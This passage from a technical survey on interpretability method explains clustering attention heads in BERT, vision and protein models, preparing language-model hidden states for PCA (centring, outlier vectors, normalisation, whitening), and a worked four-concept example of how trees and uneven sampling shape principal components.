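A score near 1 means a head fits clearly in its group, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between groups. For the division into AB and CD, the mean score is 0.74 for the tight pairs, 0.07 for the nearly equal distances and 0.47 for the row. The score is defined only for two or more groups, so it can't show that a single group would be best.

Guan and colleagues also checked whether their grouping of the 384 heads in BERT-large was stable. They fitted k-means with four groups ten times on random halves of the data and counted how often the fits agreed. In the pre-trained model, 96.0% of assignments were stable, compared with 94.4% to 96.3% in three versions fine-tuned for particular tasks.

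These figures show that the result does not depend on a lucky sample, but they give no reason to choose four groups over three or five, which were also stable. The team preferred four because people could interpret the groups and a plot seemed to show four clumps. Groups can also be stable without gaps between them. If 384 heads were spread evenly along a line, k-means with two groups would cut near the middle every time, and only the heads close to the cut would change groups.

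### Drawing heads on a page

Multidimensional scaling plots each head as a point and moves the points until the distances between them match the original table of distances between heads as closely as possible. It doesn't assign heads to groups, so viewers must judge which points form clusters.

A two-dimensional plot can't preserve every set of distances between attention heads. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart. Four equidistant heads could be plotted as a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides, so some pairs would look closer than others even though they aren't. Researchers can check for this distortion by comparing the plotted distances with the originals.

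Guan and colleagues instead used t-SNE, which is designed mainly to keep each point's neighbours close and does not preserve large distances. How well it works depends on the features. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to plot attention patterns between image patches in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, it failed to separate different patterns. Shrinking the patterns or applying PCA first helped little. Clear clusters appeared after the team kept only the strongest 1% or so of the weights, set them all to 1, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Setting the weights to 1 discards the strength of attention, so the clusters reflect the shape of the patterns.

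### Groups of heads in BERT

In 2019, Clark and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to map BERT's 144 heads by the Jensen-Shannon distances between them. The map has several clear clusters, many of which match behaviours the team had identified separately. Heads in the same layer are often close together, which surprised the team because earlier work on translation had found that encouraging heads to differ improves performance. The map suggests families of heads, but the team did not run a clustering algorithm or test for levels within the families.

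A year later, Guan and colleagues found groups of heads named for how their attention patterns look. Dense heads spread their attention widely, diagonal heads attend to nearby tokens, and vertical heads attend to special tokens and punctuation. A fourth group mixes the dense and vertical patterns. The team then removed each group and measured accuracy on a question-answering test, where the complete model scored 82.9%.

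| Group | Share of heads | Where they mainly occur | Accuracy without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.0% | Early layers | 79.9% |
| Diagonal | 25.6% | Almost all layers | 4.6% |
| Dense and vertical | 34.1% | Middle layers | 73.3% |
| Vertical | 13.3% | Higher layers | 81.4% |

The dense and diagonal groups are almost the same size, so the number of heads removed cannot explain why removing the diagonal group affects performance so much more. The clustering therefore reflects a difference between heads that matters for the model's performance. But the clustering is flat, and the dense, mixed and vertical groups could also be parts of one continuum in which attention to special tokens increases with depth.

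Bian and colleagues make a more direct claim about nesting. With row-by-row distances, they see three clusters of layers in BERT: the first four, the middle six and the last two. The middle and last clusters also form a larger cluster of eight layers. With whole-matrix distances, the structure is less clear, and mainly the middle ten layers cluster together. Further training BERT to judge whether English sentences are acceptable changes the distances by only 0.035 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

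This is nesting of the right form, but the team inferred it from heatmaps that show the layers in order. They also found that heads in neighbouring layers are more alike than heads far apart, which a gradual change with depth would also produce. Merge heights from single and average linkage would help distinguish nesting from gradual change.

The clusters may partly reflect which token serves as the attention sink. Clark and colleagues found that early heads attend to the start token, middle heads to the separator, and deep heads to commas and full stops. Attention to the separator is high in layers 5 to 10, the same six layers as the middle cluster found by Bian and colleagues. Recomputing the distances without these tokens would test this explanation.

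Bian and colleagues used the clusters to shrink BERT. They applied spectral clustering to the distances between heads on random text, kept one representative head per cluster and trained the reduced model on each task. On four of eight tasks, they could remove 85% of the heads, leaving 22 of 144, and lose less than 5% in performance. On two others, they could remove up to 75% within the same loss. The result suggests that many heads are dispensable, but it is weak evidence for these particular clusters, because the rest of the model could adapt during training and the team left comparisons with other ways of choosing heads to later work.

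### Groups in vision and protein models

Depth also dominates in a more recent study of vision transformers, which treat the patches of an image as tokens. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, clustered the heads of two versions of DINOv2, one with 72 heads and one with 144. For each of 50,000 images, they recorded the largest weight each head gives to any patch when attending from the image's summary token. Two heads count as similar if these maxima rise and fall together across images, even if the heads attend to different patches.

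With two groups, spectral clustering roughly separated the heads in the smaller model's first eight layers from those in its last four. With four groups, the distinct late group narrowed to the last two or three layers. One head in the last layer of each model broke the pattern and behaved more like heads from much earlier layers. Earlier work had divided such models into blocks of whole layers, which would have hidden these exceptions. The assignments of some heads changed slightly when the team switched to another set of images.

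In the same study, a PCA plot of the heads showed a mostly smooth transition from one layer to the next. The plot captures only 18.8% of the variance in the smaller model and 14.1% in the larger, so there could be gaps between groups of heads in directions it doesn't show. But an algorithm required to return two clusters would also split a smooth sequence of layers into an early and a late group. The evidence so far supports an ordering by depth better than it supports a tree.

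*Induction Meets Biology* found groups that correspond more closely to functions. It tested protein models, which predict missing amino acids, on proteins that contain a repeated segment. In ESM-C, 102 of 648 heads mattered consistently for this task. The study applied k-means to standardised features of these heads and found 62 relative-position heads, which attend a fixed number of positions away; 28 heads that prefer certain amino acids; and 12 induction heads.

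The choice of three groups was partly a judgement. The elbow was at $k=3$, but the silhouette score was highest at $k=2$, with $k=3$ not far behind. The study used three groups because using two tended to merge the relative-position and amino-acid heads, which manual inspection had already distinguished. A statistical test then found that every feature differed between groups, but this adds little because k-means had used the same features to make the groups as different as possible.

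A second model, ESM-3, provides better support because both criteria favoured three groups. The same types appeared, with 99, 43 and 7 heads. The induction heads are especially distinct, with a mean induction score of 0.49 in ESM-C, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for the other two groups. The amino-acid group is harder to describe by one trait. Its heads also spread their attention much more widely than the relative-position heads, and in ESM-3 some of them focus more sharply inside repeats. These heads might form a subgroup, which k-means with three groups cannot show.

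### From a tree of heads to what the model represents

If a model's heads form groups inside groups, with clear gaps between the merge heights, we might reasonably expect heads on the same branch to replace each other more easily than heads on different branches. Li and colleagues describe a possible case of such replacement in a vision transformer. A head in one layer makes every patch attend to the patch above it, and a head in the next layer does much the same. Removing the earlier head changes its layer's output considerably but barely affects the final prediction, apparently because the later head compensates.

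The prediction can also fail. In the first layer of the same model, one head makes patches attend to themselves, and removing it greatly harms the model's predictions. Heads with similar patterns lie close to it on the map but matter far less. In these heads, patches attend to themselves less strongly and less consistently across images, and the map's features largely omit this difference.

A tree of heads provides much less evidence about a hierarchy in what the model represents. A hidden state sums the outputs of the MLPs and of heads from every branch. Heads in different clusters can also be part of the same mechanism. In the protein models, for example, relative-position heads supply context in early layers, and induction heads later retrieve the missing amino acid. A mechanism for tracking nested phrases could likewise combine heads from across the tree, so their positions in the tree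 would not reveal the nesting.

The dendrogram also puts each head in a single place, although a head can have several functions. In BERT, one head is best at linking adjectives, compound nouns and auxiliary verbs to the words they belong to. Katzy and colleagues saw vertical lines and strong diagonals in one attention pattern, which they took as a hint that the head had several behaviours. In Li and colleagues' vision transformer, the patterns of many early heads cluster tightly across images, while those of later heads scatter because they depend on what the image shows.

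*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) illustrates the difference between the two hierarchies. It measures how much each head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, contributes for each image. Hierarchically clustering the heads by these contributions separates heads that the model uses for all images from heads that it uses only for some. The study also finds that images of the same kind of object, or of the same broader category, tend to involve the same heads.

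A hierarchy of concepts, such as owls within birds within animals, would have to appear among the columns of this table. The distances between rows don't depend on the images' category labels, so assigning those labels at random would leave the tree of heads unchanged.

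## Preparing hidden states for principal component analysis

Researchers use hidden states, rather than attention heads, to look for hierarchies of concepts or nested phrases. They put the hidden-state vectors in a table, one per row, subtract the average row, sometimes rescale the rows, and compute the directions of greatest variance. Their choices in these steps can create or remove the pattern in the final plot.

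### Choosing the vectors

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded vectors at six points in each layer of GPT-2 and LLaMA: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the raw outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, and the hidden state after each addition. The hidden state at the end of the layer suits most questions about concepts because it contains everything the model has added so far. Raw outputs show what the attention heads or the MLP contribute individually. Mixing attention and MLP outputs in one sample is risky because they occupied separate regions of the plot in the middle layers of both models. A principal component might therefore separate the two modules and have nothing to do with meaning.

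The results also depend heavily on the layer. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B to classify 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases, such as "This sentence is false". The first two components' combined share of the variance rose from 59.5% at layer 0 to 94.3% at layer 12, then fell to 74.4% by layer 18 and 52.4% by layer 33. Plotting several layers guards against choosing the one that happens to look most like a tree. Researchers also need to state whether they recorded the last layer before or after the model's final normalisation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured a 12-layer model in which this normalisation alone reduced the first component's share from 64% to 6%.

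The token position determines what information the hidden state can contain. In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at "owl" in "The owl saw a fish" contains nothing about "saw". Lee therefore used the last token of the prompt, where the model has read the whole statement. For a category of words, the word's own last token is a natural choice, but a study of nested phrases needs every position. If a researcher puts birds early in their sentences and fish late, PCA may separate the positions instead of the animals. Ning and colleagues averaged GPT-2's hidden states over many texts and found that the positions formed a wavy curve in every layer. Researchers can detect this problem by colouring the points by position, and avoid it by putting each word in the same place in its sentence.

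Researchers also have to decide whether to plot every occurrence of a concept or its average over several contexts. Suppose differences between concepts have a variance of 1 and differences between contexts have a variance of 9. With one context per concept, only 10% of the variance comes from the concepts. Averaging over $m$ independent contexts divides the context variance by $m$, so the concepts' share rises to 50% with 9 contexts and 80% with 36. But the average for "bat" might lie between the animal and the sports equipment, where no occurrence lies. Repeating the analysis on each half of the contexts shows whether there are enough contexts, and plotting single occurrences shows whether a word has several senses.

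Using the same sentences for every concept removes more of the context. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for languages. It subtracts each maths problem's mean hidden state over several translations, which leaves mainly the differences between languages. A study of animals could put "owl", "robin" and "trout" into the same sentences and subtract each sentence's mean. The number of concepts per category also affects the components.

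### Centring and computing the components

Call the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each with $d$ numbers. Centring subtracts their mean $\mu$ from each one, and the centred vectors form the rows of a table $X_c$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}X_c^\top X_c$$

Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The principal components are unit vectors $v_k$ that satisfy

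$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. In practice, software usually gets them from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which works on $X_c$ directly and avoids the large matrix $C$:

$$X_c = U S V^\top, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{s_k^2}{n-1}$$

The columns of $V$ are the components, and $s_k$ are the entries on the diagonal of $S$. The position of vector $i$ along component $k$, called its score, and the explained variance of that component are

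$$t_{ik} = (x_i-\mu)\cdot v_k, \qquad e_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

A PCA plot shows $t_{i1}$ against $t_{i2}$. The sign of a component is arbitrary because $-v_k$ fits as well as $v_k$, so the position of birds on the left has no meaning.

Some papers also divide each component's scores by their standard deviation. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) calls the resulting vectors "PCA-transformed", although this rescaling gives every component a variance of 1. When these vectors are plotted, a tiny difference along a component that originally had little variance can look as large as the main split between categories.

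Without centring, the first principal component tends to point towards the mean. For example, the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2) differ only in the second coordinate, but the first component of uncentred PCA lies along the first coordinate. It accounts for 97.6% of the total squared length and gives all four vectors a score of 10. With centring, the first component lies along the second coordinate and separates them. Nearly identical scores on the first component are therefore a sign that the data weren't centred. Ning and colleagues chose not to centre because they wanted to keep the position of the origin. This is useful for showing how far vectors lie from zero, but the resulting percentages are shares of squared length and aren't comparable with explained variance.

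Centring also creates patterns of its own. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) warns that the mean cosine between centred vectors is a mathematical consequence of centring. The centred vectors sum to zero, so if all $n$ of them have equal lengths, the mean cosine over all pairs is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-1/3$ for any four concepts.

### When vector length takes over the first component

Suppose a text has 100 tokens. The hidden state of the first token has length 1000, and the others have length 10 and point in random directions. After centring, about 99% of the variance lies along the direction of the first token's hidden state. The first principal component then separates that token from the other 99, which appear as a single dot. Centring doesn't fix this because the long vector shifts the mean by only about 10.

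These proportions are realistic. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found at most four extremely large values among about 40,000 in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B on a short text. For an uncentred table, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one long vector forces a dominant direction:

$$s_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

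Here $M$ is the squared length of the long vector, $R$ is the total squared length of the others, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others align with it. In the example, $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so the leading direction holds at least 99% of the squared length even if $\alpha$ is 0. The team also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the start token. The start token's length then stayed within twice that of the other tokens, and the hidden states no longer collapsed onto one direction.

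Differences in length can also dominate the first component when no single token stands out. If all the vectors point in nearly the same direction $u$ but differ in length, then $x_i = L_i u + r_i$, where $L_i$ is close to the vector's length and $r_i$ is a small remainder. Centring subtracts the mean of $L_i$ from the part along $u$ but leaves its variance unchanged. If the lengths have a variance of 100 and the remainders have a total variance of 9, the first component holds about 92% of the variance and ranks the vectors by length.

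Lee found this pattern at layer 12 of Gemma 3. The first component explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores correlated with vector length at 0.99995. After Lee divided every vector by its length, the first component explained only 26.1%. Dropping the first token of the text would have changed nothing, because Lee had recorded only the last token of each prompt.

The quickest check is the correlation with vector length, where a value near 1 or −1 means that the plot's main axis shows length. The axis may still be meaningful, since length could differ between categories. Repeating PCA on vectors of equal length shows which groups remain once length no longer varies. Dropping the first token shows whether that token was responsible. Delisle and Tan tested dropping the first token at the middle layer of several models, on texts of up to 128 tokens, and the table gives the first component's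 share of the variance.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first token is enough for GPT-2 and for Llama with its usual start token, but a dominant direction remains in Pythia and Qwen. The tokens responsible can also change with depth. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens whose hidden states had ordinary norms until layer 22 and very large norms afterwards.

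Removing unusually long vectors, wherever they occur, is therefore safer. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed vectors longer than five times the median length. At layer 7, this removed 0.8% of the vectors and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The threshold needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, a threshold of twenty times the median removed nothing and left the share at 75%, while five times the median reduced it to 8%.

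If the long vectors have to stay in the sample, researchers can remove their direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once this direction appears, it stays nearly the same across inputs and later layers. When the first component captures the direction cleanly, plotting the second and third components has the same effect as removing it.

Extreme coordinates are a related problem that affects columns of the table instead of rows. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the coordinate with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, and the top five held 19%. To check its results, the paper repeats the analysis with those five coordinates capped at three standard deviations from their means. These shares are much smaller than those of the first components in the table, so the effect of a few large values depends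 on the model and the sample.

### Making all vectors the same length

Dividing each hidden state by its length keeps only its direction. One argument for this is that GPT-2 and LLaMA normalise the hidden state before every attention and MLP step, so these steps depend mainly on direction. The division also prevents an outlier's length from giving it extra weight, so Ning and colleagues could include the first token in some of their plots.

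The length of a hidden state affects how much later layers can change its direction. Adding a vector of length 5 can turn a hidden state of length 10 considerably but barely turns one of length 1000. Normalisation discards this difference in length. It also enlarges the noise in short vectors, so groups that disappear when the researcher removes the shortest vectors may be artefacts of that noise.

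The order of centring and dividing each vector by its length also matters. Dividing first removes differences in distance from zero. If centring comes first, division removes differences in distance from the mean, so a typical bird, whose vector lies close to the mean of the birds, would end up as far from that mean as an unusual one. *Beyond Accuracy* divides after subtracting each problem's mean, which makes sense there because every problem then contributes differences of the same size. It sets a minimum for the divisor to avoid dividing by almost zero.

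### What whitening assumes

Whitening rescales the directions of the space instead of the individual vectors. It takes the mean $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and covariance $C_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference set and computes

$$w_i = C_{\text{ref}}^{-1/2}(x_i - \mu_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose the reference set has a variance of 100 along a direction for word frequency and 1 along a direction that separates birds from fish. If "owl" and "trout" differ by 10 along the first direction and by 3 along the second, frequency accounts for most of the distance between them. Whitening divides each difference by the standard deviation along its direction, 10 and 1, which leaves differences of 1 and 3, so the direction separating birds from fish now accounts for most of the distance.

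Whitening is based on the assumption that a difference should count in proportion to how unusual it is in the reference set. This makes sense if the high-variance directions contain things like word frequency, but it does harm if they contain the broad categories and the low-variance directions contain noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured the effect in models that turn images or captions into vectors. The leading directions held 66% to 69% of the squared length before whitening and 9% to 27% afterwards.

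A common safeguard is to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to every variance before dividing. Delisle and Tan use $\epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$ and divide each direction by $\sqrt{\lambda_k+\epsilon}$. If the largest variance is 10,000, then $\epsilon$ is 1, and a direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps roughly its original size instead of growing tenfold. If the plot changes greatly with $\epsilon$, it depends on directions in which the vectors hardly vary.

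The covariance used for whitening must come from a larger set of vectors than the set in the plot. A set whitened with its own covariance has the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot identify a leading component. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that any rotation of whitened vectors is also white, which makes the axes arbitrary. Researchers can instead whiten with the covariance of the whole vocabulary and then run PCA on only the plotted words, such as animal names.

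### Unembedding vectors and hidden states

The strongest case for whitening concerns unembedding vectors. Write an item's score as $h \cdot g$, with $h$ for the last hidden state and $g$ for the unembedding vector. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A^{-\top}h)\cdot(Ag) = h\cdot g$$

Stretching all the unembedding vectors along one axis and shrinking the hidden states to match would therefore leave the predictions unchanged. The ordinary distances between unembedding vectors would change, and so would their principal components. Whitening with the covariance of the whole vocabulary gives the same distances whichever $A$ is used. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) use this form of whitening in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives it some practical support, because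 a network trained to break unembedding vectors into simpler features found no coherent ones without whitening.

But whitening also pushes vectors towards right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found nearly perpendicular directions even for random categories and for untrained unembedding vectors. Anyone who reports right angles after whitening needs to run the same procedure on random categories for comparison.

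PCA on unembedding vectors shows how the model arranges its output vocabulary independently of any sentence, while PCA on hidden states shows how individual occurrences of words differ in context. In the last layer, the hidden state at "owl" gives high scores to words likely to come next, such as "hooted", so there is no reason to expect it to be near the unembedding vector of "owl". Finding a tree of animals among the unembedding vectors therefore doesn't show that the model arranges animals the same way when it processes text about them.

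### How many components to report

A figure for explained variance applies only to the vectors used to fit the components. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) ran PCA on one vector for each of several hundred roles that language models can play. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among roles. The same components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance among 18,777 ordinary chat responses, so the differences between roles are a limited part of how responses differ.

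The number of vectors also affects the share of variance each component explains. After centring, $n$ vectors have at most $n-1$ components with any variance. With five concepts, the first two components therefore always explain at least half the variance, even if the vectors are random. With Lee's 85 prompts, the average share over the 84 possible components is only 1.2%. Researchers should report $n$ and the share for every component, not only the two in the plot.

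A common rule keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, found problems with this rule in ResNet-18, an image classifier. In the later half of the network, components with 20% to 40% of the variance were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy, so the rule would keep too many. In earlier layers, one type of classifier kept improving as they added components with very little variance, which the rule would discard. Lee's statements showed no clean clusters for the four labels, yet a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where chance is 0.50.

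For a hierarchy, it makes more sense to keep adding components until new ones no longer separate finer branches on held-out contexts. Shuffling each column of the table separately gives a baseline, because it preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the relations between coordinates. Components that explain no more variance than their shuffled counterparts are hard to distinguish from chance.

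### Comparing layers and models

Each PCA fit has its own axes, and Lee fitted PCA separately at each layer. The first component at layer 12 ranks vectors by length, but the first component at layer 18 may capture something else. If "owl" appears on the left in one plot and on the right in the next, its hidden state has not necessarily changed, because the component may have changed sign or swapped places with another.

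Fitting one PCA to all the layers gives them common axes. Ning and colleagues did this and found a clear progression from layer to layer in both models. They first had to make all vectors the same length, because later layers have longer vectors that would otherwise dominate. *PRISM* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, instead centres each layer $l$ separately and divides it by its typical size before one shared fit:

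$$\tilde{x}_{i,l} = \frac{x_{i,l}-\mu_l}{\rho_l}, \qquad \rho_l = \sqrt{\frac{1}{nd}\sum_i \lVert x_{i,l}-\mu_l\rVert^2}$$

This removes the average movement between layers, which helps when comparing how concepts are arranged within each layer but would erase much of the progression that Ning and colleagues wanted to show. Another option is to fit PCA at one layer and apply the same components to the others. The plots are then comparable, but they omit anything that varies only in other directions.

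Researchers can also compare whole subspaces. If the columns of $V_a$ and $V_b$ are the first $r$ components from two fits in the same space, their overlap is

$$\lVert V_a^\top V_b\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_k$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues use this sum to compare heads. If two layers have the same first two components in the opposite order, the cosine between their first components is 0, but the overlap is 2, the maximum for $r=2$. Gemma 3 4B's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions, and two random planes in a space of that size have an average overlap of 0.0016.

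The formula assumes that the coordinates correspond. This assumption is reasonable for layers of one model, which all add to the same running total, and for a model before and after further training. *The Assistant Axis* found nearly identical components in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B when both processed the same responses. Two models trained separately share no coordinates and may have hidden states of different sizes. Researchers can still give them the same inputs and compare the distances between concepts or the tables of scores. SVCCA, a method that Harley and colleagues describe, applies the SVD to each model's hidden states and then finds combinations of components that correlate across the two models. It needs many more inputs than components. With only ten concepts and nine components from each model, the correlations are perfect for almost any two sets of vectors.

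## How a tree appears in principal components, with a worked example

When the inner products between concept vectors get smaller as the concepts get farther apart in a tree, the first principal components usually separate the tree's broadest branches, and later ones separate finer branches. Nava and Wyart call this arrangement a hierarchical splitting geometry. An example with four concepts shows how it arises and how an uneven sample can reverse the order.

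### Four concepts

Suppose a tree divides organisms into animals and plants, animals into "bird" and "fish", and plants into "flower" and "tree". Each of the four concepts has a vector of length 1. Siblings have an inner product of 0.6, and an animal and a plant have an inner product of 0.2. The table of inner products, or Gram matrix, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.2 & 0.2\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 1 & 0.6\\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

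An eigenvector of $G$ assigns one number to each concept. For centred vectors, multiplying a unit-length eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the concepts' scores on one principal component. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared scores, which we call the component's scatter. Scatter is $n-1$ times the variance, so a component's share of the total scatter equals its share of the total variance.

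The eigenvectors are easy to guess and check. Multiplying $G$ by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.0 in every row. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.2 in the first two rows and −1.2 in the others. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in the first row.

| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, "tree" | What it separates | Eigenvalue | Share after centring |
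|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 2.0 | – |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Animals from plants | 1.2 | 60% |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Bird from fish | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Flower from "tree" | 0.4 | 20% |

Centring removes the constant pattern and leaves the other three unchanged, because their entries sum to zero. The three remaining eigenvalues add up to 2.0, and dividing each by this total gives the shares in the last column. On the first component, both animals score 0.55 and both plants score −0.55.

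### Why the broad split comes first

If siblings have inner product $a$, and an animal and a plant have inner product $b$, the broad split has eigenvalue $1 + a - 2b$ and each sibling split has eigenvalue $1 - a$. The broad split's eigenvalue is larger exactly when $a > b$, meaning siblings are more alike than concepts from different branches.

A result in *Sparsification of Large Ultrametric Matrices* (Gorman and Lladser, 2022) extends this reasoning to larger trees. The paper studies covariance matrices of evolutionary trees, in which the entry for two leaves is the total length of the branches the two share on their way to the root. In the four-concept tree, a trunk of length 0.2 above "organism" is part of every leaf's path to the root. The branches to "animal" and "plant" are each 0.4 long, as are the four branches to the leaves.

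To find the eigenvalue of the split at a node, we follow the path from a leaf below it up to the node, multiply the length of each branch by the number of leaves below that branch, and add up the results. If every leaf below the node gives the same total, the split is an exact eigenvector and the total is its eigenvalue. From "bird" to "animal" the total is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Continuing to "organism" adds 2 × 0.4, bringing the total to 1.2, and the trunk adds 4 × 0.2, bringing it to 2.0.

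The walk to a higher node includes the walk to any lower node on the same path, so the total never falls on the way up. This is why broad splits come before the finer splits inside them. *Sparsification of Phylogenetic Covariance Matrices of k-Regular Trees* (2024) similarly describes the eigenvalues of such matrices as non-negative functions that decrease from the root towards the leaves. This argument only orders splits on the same path, so a fine split among animals can come before a broader one among plants.

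### Components with equal scatter

The two sibling splits both have an eigenvalue of 0.4, so any combination of them is also an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. One such combination, (1, −1, 1, −1), groups "bird" with "flower" and "fish" with "tree". PCA software may return this pattern as the second component, and someone looking at the plot might invent a meaning for it, such as whether people find the thing pretty.

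With real vectors the two eigenvalues are never exactly equal, but when they are close, a change of 0.01 in a few inner products can change what the second component seems to show. If the inner product of bird and fish is 0.59 and that of flower and "tree" is 0.61, the components match the two sibling splits, with eigenvalues of 0.41 and 0.39. If instead both inner products are 0.60, but those of bird–flower and fish–"tree" are 0.21 and those of the other two cross pairs are 0.19, the components are the mixed patterns, with eigenvalues of 0.42 and 0.38.

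The plane of the second and third components is much more stable than either axis, but a plot of it can mislead. Siblings are 0.89 apart in the plot, while bird and flower are only 0.63 apart, because the plot leaves out the first component, which separates animals from plants.

Ties become more common in larger trees. With eight leaves and two branches at every node, one component separates the halves, two tied components separate the quarters, and four tied components separate the individual leaves. A node with three children also produces a tie by itself, because separating three groups takes two directions. Nava and Wyart show that a node with $b$ interchangeable branches gives $b-1$ tied components for each pattern of depth below it.

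### When one branch is sampled more often

Suppose a researcher plots one vector per occurrence and the texts mention each animal ten times as often as each plant. The sample has ten vectors for "bird", ten for "fish", one for "flower" and one for "tree". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all occurrences of a concept have the same vector.

The squared distance between bird and fish is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. Each is half as far from their midpoint as from the other, so its squared distance from the midpoint is 0.8/4 = 0.2. With 20 animal vectors, the scatter of the bird–fish split is 20 × 0.2 = 4.0.

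For animals against plants, the calculation needs the distance $D$ between the centres of the two groups. The balanced example put them at 0.55 and −0.55 along the first component, and without rounding $D^2$ is 1.2. If the groups have $n_1$ and $n_2$ vectors, the overall mean lies closer to the larger group, at a distance of $n_2 D/(n_1+n_2)$ from its centre and $n_1 D/(n_1+n_2)$ from the other. The scatter is

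$$n_1\left(\frac{n_2 D}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 + n_2\left(\frac{n_1 D}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2 = \frac{20\times 2}{22}\times 1.2 \approx 2.18$$

The first component therefore separates bird from fish and explains 61% of the variance, while the second captures the broad split and explains 33%. Both plants score zero on the first component, so they look like something halfway between bird and fish.

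If each animal appears $r$ times as often as each plant, the bird–fish scatter is $0.4r$ and the animal–plant scatter is $2.4r/(r+1)$. They are equal when $r = 5$. Above that, the order reverses and the bird–fish scatter is larger.

| Occurrences of each animal per plant | Animals against plants | Bird against fish | Flower against "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
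| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 2.29 | 8.00 | 0.40 |

Adding animals to the sample increases the bird–fish scatter without limit, but the animal–plant scatter stays below 2.4. The mean moves towards the animals as their share grows, so once they make up most of the sample, extra animals add almost nothing to the animal–plant scatter.

Geneticists know this problem well because they use PCA to study populations related by a genealogical tree. McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, showed that the larger of two samples lies closer to the origin, as the animals do here. He also analysed nine populations on a grid, each exchanging migrants with its neighbours. When the samples were equal in size, the first two components reproduced the grid, but unequal samples distorted it. In an example from *Theoretical Formulation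 of Principal Components Analysis*, three populations have the same variances and covariances, and unequal sample sizes alone space them unevenly on the plot.

McVean thought the only way to avoid the distortion was to subsample the groups to more equal sizes. For language models, averaging each concept's occurrences has a similar effect. In the example, it restores the shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* argues that equal sampling helps only if the groups also contribute evenly to the covariance.

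The four concepts partly support this objection. Suppose the inner product of bird with itself, and of fish with itself, is 3 instead of 1, and every other number in $G$ stays the same. Each concept still appears once, and siblings are still more alike than concepts from different branches. But the bird–fish split now has a scatter of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, while the animal–plant split has only 2.2. Equal sampling therefore doesn't prevent a reversal caused by differences in vector length.

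### Trees that include their inner nodes

In WordNet, "animal" and "organism" are words too, so they have vectors of their own. The theorems of Nava and Wyart cover this case. They start from a measure of how much more often two words occur near each other than their frequencies would suggest:

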